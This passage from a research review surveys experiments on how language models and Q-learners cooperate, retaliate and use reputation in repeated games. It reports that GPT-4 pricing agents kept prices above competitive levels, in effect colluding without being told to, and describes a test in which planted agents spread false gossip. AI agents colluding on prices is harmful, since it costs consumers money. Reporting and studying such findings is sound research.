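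Comparisons between small and large models are also less reliable than they seem. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another and fixed programs, with five trials for each combination. Nine larger models played only the programs, with one trial each. A conditional cooperator's cooperation rate depends on its partners, so the gap between about 40% for Anthropic's small Haiku models and about 70% for its larger ones may partly reflect which opponents they faced. Differences among models tested in the same way are more reliable, and many are still large.

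The newest models in this comparison include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all available by spring 2026. Cooperation changed so much between versions that these results are a poor guide to how later versions play.

### How much does the wording matter?

Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt and asked the same five questions. The table shows the strategies closest to the answers.

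| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
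| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Telling a model to maximise its points hardly changes its task, because the original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points. Yet Claude switched from Forgiver to constant defection when given this instruction. Gemini and GPT-4o also defected in every first round, and after mutual cooperation they cooperated only 24% and 30% of the time, respectively.

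The extra sentence asked the models to maximise points, but it lowered the scores of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. Pal and colleagues calculated how the five strategies would score against one another and against copies of themselves at δ = 0.99. Without the extra sentence, these three models averaged between 2.9 and 3 points a round. With it, they averaged 1.36, while Llama's grim trigger averaged 1.79. The three models seem to have associated maximising points with the standard advice for a single round, which is to defect.

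Prompt language and payoff size also affect how models play. Huynh and colleagues (2025) told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and GPT-4o that they would play exactly ten rounds, then labeled the models' play using a classifier trained on known strategies. Pal and colleagues report that the labels depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese, and on the size of the payoffs. Translating a prompt or scaling every payoff by the same factor does not change the incentives.

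These results make it harder to call a strategy unprompted, because a researcher has to describe the goal to the model. Two descriptions that an economist would consider equivalent can lead it to play grim trigger under one and constant defection under the other.

### What happens when the models remember more?

Most of the questions so far described only one previous round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, some answers changed in surprising ways. Suppose Ann and Ben are copies of the same model and have been cooperating until Ann defects by accident. The table shows how play continues if each model always gives its most common answer, with Ann's move listed first.

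| Model and memory | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one round | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Claude, two rounds | DC | DD | CD | DD | DC |
| GPT-4o, two rounds | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Llama, two rounds | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC |

When Claude sees the previous two rounds instead of one, it no longer makes amends immediately after defecting, and it punishes its partner's defection for two rounds. A mistake can therefore trap two copies of Claude in a cycle worth 1.75 points a round, compared with 2.5 when they see only one round. Pal and colleagues still classify the two-round strategy as an equilibrium because players who never make mistakes do not enter the cycle.

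Llama became slower to retaliate. It cooperated after a first defection 76% of the time but never after a second in a row, much like people in noisy games. Two copies of Llama would therefore return to full cooperation within two rounds. However, a hostile partner could exploit this leniency by defecting every second round and average more than 3.6 points, so Llama's strategy was not an equilibrium.

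*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer histories. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 probability of continuing after each round. The prompt gave this probability, told the models to aim for long-term reward and asked them to write out their reasoning before choosing. The study covered seven openly available models and four games, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

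In the prisoner's dilemma itself, only two models were affected. The table shows how often the models cooperated, in per cent.

| Visible rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | The other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 82 | 3 to 54 |
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| 5 | 36 | 94 | 100 |
| 10 | 23 | 96 | 100 |
| 80 | 21 | 85 | 100 |

In theory, a longer memory never reduces the strategies available to a player, who can always ignore the older rounds. But older rounds did affect how GPT-OSS-20B played. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defection and the retaliation for it stay in the prompt for many rounds and make further defections more likely.

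Liu and colleagues tested this in a trust game, another dilemma in which both players do better by cooperating. Each model could see 80 rounds, but the oldest 78 were replaced with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models although the prompt was as long as before, so the models were reacting to what the history contained. This is good evidence of conditional play, but it doesn't show whether the models respond harshly enough to deter a partner from defecting. The five models that always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma don't show this either, because they never saw a defection.

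Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on written reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds, taken from a game about contributing to a common pool. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 85% to 100%, and it also rose in two other games that were not part of the training. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think further ahead or just to cooperate. Testing it against a partner that defects would help show which.

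Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently in each of the three studies. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. With the longer histories in Liu and colleagues' study, it cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated after 14.3% of its partner's cooperative moves and 22.2% of its partner's defections, the reverse of reciprocity. The studies used different prompts, games and degrees of randomness in the model's answers, so a strategy measured in one may not carry over to another.

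### Do language models keep prices high out of fear of a price war?

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) gave language models the pricing task that Calvano and colleagues had given to Q-learners. Agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. Each agent saw the recent market history and the plans it had written for itself in earlier rounds.

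The instructions asked the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. One version also told them not to undermine profitability. The other reminded them that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices. As in Pal and colleagues' experiment, a small difference in wording had a large effect.

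To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues studied the agents' written plans and how their content affected prices. They concluded that concern about setting off a price war contributed. This is more direct evidence than a price series, because an agent that avoids undercutting for this reason is responding to an expected punishment.

However, the rival does not have to be willing to carry out that punishment. Two agents could each keep their prices high to avoid a price war that neither would start, and Tran and Yu's models almost never started one. The agents' expectation of a war probably came from their training text, which is full of stories about price wars. A Q-learner, by contrast, has to go through a price war before it can learn to avoid one.

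### Are the models recalling strategies or working them out?

Neutral labels do little to settle this question, since a model can still recognise the prisoner's dilemma by the order of its payoffs.

The best evidence that language models recall strategies is that some models kept the same strategy when it no longer made sense. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver when told the game had an even chance of ending, and also when a constant defector would have earned 14 points a round against it. GPT-4o and Llama opened by cooperating even when this could not benefit the pair. These models behaved as if they had recognised a repeated dilemma and applied a familiar rule for it. The three models that turned to constant defection when told to maximise their points may likewise have switched from one familiar rule to another.

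If the models were only recalling strategies, they should also do worse where less has been published. Claude's answers for two rounds of memory fit this prediction, because two copies of the same strategy never recover from a mistake. But Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all gave two-round answers that formed an equilibrium, so unfamiliarity did not stop them from finding strategies that deter defection.

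GPT-5 shows the clearest signs of reasoning about incentives. It became less forgiving as the expected length of the game fell and defection became more profitable, nearly stopped cooperating when cooperation had no joint benefit, and defected when it knew the round was the last. But it still didn't calculate an equilibrium. At every stopping probability that Pal and colleagues stated, a partner could have earned a higher payoff by doing something other than cooperating with it.

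No threat can support cooperation if the players see no past rounds. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote out their reasoning cooperated much less without a history than with one visible round. Gemma-3-12B, for example, went from 3% with no history to 100% with one round. When the models answered without written reasoning, five of the seven earned practically the full payoff from mutual cooperation even with no history. The models cooperated by habit, and they noticed that punishment was impossible only when they reasoned about the game.

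Reasoning sometimes made the models less cooperative when punishment was possible. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. In the prisoner's dilemma, scores were on a scale where mutual defection gives about 100 and mutual cooperation 200. With five visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B scored an average of 181 without written reasoning and 128 with it. With 80 visible rounds, the difference was only 3 points. Liu and colleagues observe that the written reasoning often lists past defections, which makes it easier to justify another one.

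A model that reasons may thus abandon cooperation it would otherwise have continued by default, either because it infers that nothing enforces cooperation or because it keeps reacting to past defections. In the first case, it has no incentive to cooperate. In the second, its retaliation ends an arrangement that would have given both players higher payoffs.

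## Do learning agents use reputation among strangers?

When partners change every round, the threat of punishment has to come from later partners, who can rely on an agent's reputation. In this section, reputation means a record of past conduct, such as a label, a list of past moves or a log of other players' comments. Using reputation strategically involves treating partners according to their records and protecting one's own record because later partners will respond to it.

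### Q-learners with a ready-made norm

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Q-learners a reputation system and left them to learn how to use it. In each round, randomly matched pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained b points. Each agent had a label, 0 or 1, that its partner could see.

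The designers supplied the social norm, which is the rule for updating labels. They chose stern judging, under which an agent gets a 1 for cooperating with a partner labelled 1 or defecting on a partner labelled 0, and a 0 otherwise. Unlike the standing rule, stern judging also penalises cooperating with a partner labelled 0. The agents didn't know that 1 was meant to be good, and no agent in the group was programmed to reciprocate.

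The agents had a strong incentive to use the labels. If everyone else cooperates only with partners labelled 1, an agent that cooperates with such a partner gives up 1 point now and gains b points in the next round. With b = 5 and the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the net gain is 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95 points.

Even so, the agents mostly learned to ignore the labels and defect. After 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, stern judging made almost no difference compared with an ineffective norm at b = 5. At b = 10, the agents reached about 40% cooperation. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who do well, predict about 70% under stern judging at b = 5.

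Anastassacos and colleagues point out that constant defection is still an equilibrium. Stern judging also makes that equilibrium hard to leave. An agent that always defects is labelled 1 after meeting a partner labelled 0, and 0 after meeting a partner labelled 1. In a group of constant defectors, about half the agents are therefore labelled 1 on average, and the labels don't help predict who might cooperate. An agent that starts cooperating with partners labelled 1 loses a point in about half its rounds and gets nothing back.

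The way the agents learned may have been a further obstacle. According to the paper, a learner's situation consisted of its partner's label. A learner's move changes its own label but not its next partner's, so both moves appear to lead to equally good situations. The reward for a good label arrives one round later, and the learner credits it to its move in that round. Cooperating therefore looks 1 point worse than defecting, however large b is. The paper also describes strategies that depend on the agent's own label, and this problem would disappear if the simulations included that label in the learner's situation. If they didn't, the 40% cooperation at b = 10 must have come from something other than valuing a good reputation, perhaps a coupling of estimates like the one between memoryless Q-learners.

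Anastassacos and colleagues helped learners cooperate by seeding the group with fixed agents that steered the others towards cooperation, and by giving learners a bonus proportional to how well their own strategy would do against itself. Constant defection earns no bonus, because two defectors get 0 each. Together, these additions stabilised cooperation even when the agents also had to learn the norm, by assigning labels to one another. But the bonus changes the agents' rewards, so this cooperation is not a response to the game's payoffs alone.

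In most later work, the designers specify more of how agents use reputation. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, list Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, among the approaches with fixed norms designed for a particular game. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation determines how much weight an agent gives to different sources of information while it learns. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) makes agents' exploration depend on reputation. Such designs can show that reputation helps learners cooperate, but the designers decided in advance that reputation would affect learning.

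### Six language models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models, which don't have to discover what a record of past play is, use one. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own total points, and the moves had neutral names such as A0 and A1.

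The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each decided whether to pay 1 point into a pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both got that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number got 2 points more than that number and the other got 2 points less.
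- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds.

Tewolde and colleagues compared a single round, repeated play with the same partners, and play with partners who changed every round. When partners changed, the models saw either the current partner's record or higher-order records, which also covered that partner's past partners, their partners and so on. The continuation probability δ was 0.8, and histories went back three rounds.

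The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this number is also the cooperation rate, because each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player who makes it and gives the other player 2. The second column shows grim trigger's threshold for each game.

| Game | Lowest δ | Single round | Same partners | Partner's record | Higher-order records |
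|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly always, so their cooperation in the longer games was not just habit. Repetition raised average cooperation far more than records did, although δ = 0.8 was high enough to support cooperation in all four games, even if punishment lasted only the three visible rounds. In the trust game, for example, a player who keeps the proceeds gains 10 points but would then lose 6 in each of the next three rounds, or 11.7 in total after discounting.

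The models' success doesn't follow the thresholds. By the thresholds, cooperation is easiest to enforce in the traveller's dilemma, where records didn't help, and hardest in the trust game, where they helped most. The trust game may be easier for the models because only one player is tempted to cheat. The investor does best by investing whenever the other player shares.

Much of the failure to cooperate came in the first round, before there was any record of past play. In that round of the games with changing partners, the models other than Gemini chose the uncooperative move 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so they often missed the chance to start with a good record.

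Tewolde and colleagues also tested two arrangements that replace threats with commitments. In one, players could let a mediator with a published plan move for them. In the other, they could sign a contract that set payments between them based on their actions. Mediation scored 0.70 and contracts scored 0.80, so the models could find arrangements that rewarded cooperation when they didn't have to rely on strangers to punish defectors.

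### Does more information make reputation work worse?

In theory, higher-order records should help, because a player needs to know whether a past defection was an offence or a punishment. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these records can support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they cover the whole history of play. For simpler records, and for any records that go back only a fixed number of rounds, as in the experiment, they prove only that cooperation can be supported in a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker result. Yet the models did worse with higher-order records. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, did more harm than good.

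The evidence for harm from higher-order records is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma than in the overall averages. Tewolde and colleagues ran that game with five combinations of δ and history length. Higher-order records did better than simple ones in two of the five and worse in three, once by less than a percentage point. Most of the difference in the averages comes from the trust game.

The extra information may also have been less useful than it sounds. The sample prompt for higher-order records gives both players' moves and points for each past match. If the simpler records used the same format, they were already second-order records, which are enough to tell most punishments from offences.

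A model that treats justified punishment as an offence can spread defection through a whole group. Suppose one of six players always defects, and the others rightly defect on it once they have seen its record. If pairs are drawn at random each round, each of the others has a 49% chance of meeting the defector at least once in three rounds, so about half of them would soon have a defection on their own records. Players who read every defection as an offence would then punish them too, and the punishments would keep spreading. With fixed partners, the damage would stay within the pairs that include the defector.

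### Why did a longer future go with less cooperation?

A reputation is worth more when the game is likely to last longer, so a model that uses it strategically should cooperate at least as much when δ rises. With changing partners, Tewolde and colleagues found roughly the opposite. The table shows the models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma with three rounds of history.

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
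|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 86% | 77% | 84% |
| Partner's record | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| Higher-order records | 47% | 36% | 41% |

Only the middle row falls steadily, and part of that fall may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. They ran each match for 15 rounds instead of ending it at random, and weighted each round δ times as much as the one before. The first three rounds make up 66% of the total weight at δ = 0.7 but only 34% at δ = 0.9. Suppose a group cooperates 80% of the time in the first three rounds and 20% after that, whatever δ is. Its weighted average would still fall from 60% at δ = 0.7 to 40% at δ = 0.9.

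Cooperation seems to have declined after the start. With changing partners, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. No partner has a history in the first round, so this comparison is partly between the first round and later ones. The decline and the weighting together could explain much of the puzzling effect of δ. Testing this would require comparing cooperation round by round at each δ.

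The weaker response to cooperative partners is harder to dismiss. Agents have little reason to earn a good record if it brings no better treatment than having no record. A partner who cooperated last time may still have had older defections on record, and the model may have expected retaliation for its own defections, but the pattern still fits poorly with a community that rewards good conduct.

The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they did not reliably cooperate with partners who had a clean record. Their written reasoning was consistent with this behavior. When partners changed, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, and none appealed to reciprocity.

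### What selection adds

Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six models. At each step, they calculated each model's average payoff against the current mix and increased the shares of those that earned more. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff had risen from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games and fallen from 0.07 to 0.02 in single-round games.

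For example, suppose half the players use grim trigger and half always defect, with δ = 0.8 and the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above.

| | Against grim trigger | Against "always defect" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Players using grim trigger earn more, so their share grows. They then meet more partners that cooperate, and their advantage increases until almost nobody defects. The same process would have led to constant defection if fewer than a quarter of the players had started with grim trigger.

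The rise to 0.99 is good evidence that conditional cooperation is advantageous among these models when partners stay the same. It isn't evidence of learning, because no model changed its strategy. It also doesn't show whether selection would make reputation effective when partners change. Tewolde and colleagues did not calculate a comparable figure for that case, because a model's payoff there depends on the whole group and can't be worked out from separate match-ups.

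### Gossip and the donation game

Earlier work used the donation game, in which one player can give up some payoff so that another gains more than the first gives up. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had copies of the same model play it with one another. According to Tewolde and colleagues, the agents saw their partner's action in the last round and the actions of earlier partners in the chain. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium.

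Zhu and colleagues replaced the record of moves with gossip. A donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5. The recipient then wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent switched roles and moved to a new partner for the next round, and no pair met twice. All the agents in a group used the same model, and each was told to maximise its own long-run payoff.

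Without gossip, only the recipient learns what a donor did, and never donating is the sole equilibrium. With truthful gossip, a donor who gives up 1 point now can expect 5 in the next round, so donating is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. The table shows the donation rates (in per cent) of seven of the eight models when the researchers told them that the game would go on indefinitely.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
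|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 |

The eighth model, Llama 4 Maverick, went from 0% without gossip to 94% with it at δ = 0.99. These are averages over five runs, with standard errors above 20 points for Qwen and Gemini. The runs were also short, and the reputation scores imply that each agent had only four chances to donate.

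DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behaved nearly as the theory predicts, donating when gossip made it worthwhile and stopping when δ fell below 0.2. GPT-4o Mini donated as much at δ = 0.1, where no threat could make donating worthwhile, as it did at δ = 0.99, so its high rate at δ = 0.99 is weak evidence that it was responding to reputation. When Zhu and colleagues announced a fixed last round, the reasoning models mostly did not donate despite the gossip, while some of the other models kept donating.

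These results are easier to interpret than the effect of δ in CoopEval, because Zhu and colleagues counted donations without weighting early rounds more heavily and used values of δ on both sides of the threshold. All three values in CoopEval were above it, so the theory didn't require cooperation to change.

Agents also used gossip against defectors. When the researchers added an agent that never donated, the others gave it less as its refusals accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused to donate, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most of the models still earned more than these two.

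In the gossip equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, recipients truthfully report what donors did, and nobody donates to a player with a reported refusal. The punishment isn't credible as described. Suppose Ann has a clean record and meets Ben, who has a bad one. If she refuses him, as the equilibrium requires, he reports her and she never receives anything again. If she donates, she loses 1 point but gets 5 in the next round, so she would rather donate. This is the problem of justified defection again. The standing rule solves it and keeps the threshold at 0.2. Since all messages are public, everyone can see that Ben was in bad standing and ignore his complaint.

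Using words also gave the language models an advantage over the Q-learners, because they had already learned from their training text that "selfish" is a criticism. A Q-learner has to learn what a label means while the other agents are still changing how they respond to it. When Zhu and colleagues let recipients send only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning for either, cooperation dropped sharply. An explicit convention helped, though several models still did worse than with full messages.

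### What were the models told about reputation?

Tewolde and colleagues told the models that players they met later would see their current move and might respond to it. They did not use the word "reputation" in their instructions or suggest a rule for judging partners. The models still had to work out whom to punish and whether to protect their own records. This is grade 3 on the earlier scale of help because the instructions contain a hint.

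The models did better when they kept the same partners, and the hint cannot explain this because it was nearly the same in both settings. They seem to understand retaliation between two players much better than a system in which strangers enforce one another's good behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues told their agents much more. They told donors that the recipient's message would stay in a permanent log visible to all future agents, who might act on it. They told recipients that a message could affect how others treated the donor, and asked them to use the log to judge whether the donor was trustworthy. Since agents switched roles, each received both sets of instructions. Zhu and colleagues state that their description of the agents' objective does not prescribe reputation tracking. That is correct, but their instructions for writing gossip do ask for it.

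Some versions of the prompt also explained how to check for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues report that this explanation helped some weaker models but was not the main reason for cooperation. The version without gossip left out both the messages and the explanation of what they could do, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having the information from the effect of being told how it matters.

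In the gossip experiment, therefore, models followed a reputation system once it was described to them, and the best of them adjusted sensibly to δ. CoopEval provides the best evidence that models use records without being given a rule, but they mainly use them to punish defectors. The Q-learners received no explanation, and they mostly failed to use reputation until the designers added cooperative agents or changed the rewards. Repeating the gossip experiment with the public log but no mention of its consequences would show how much the language models can work out for themselves.
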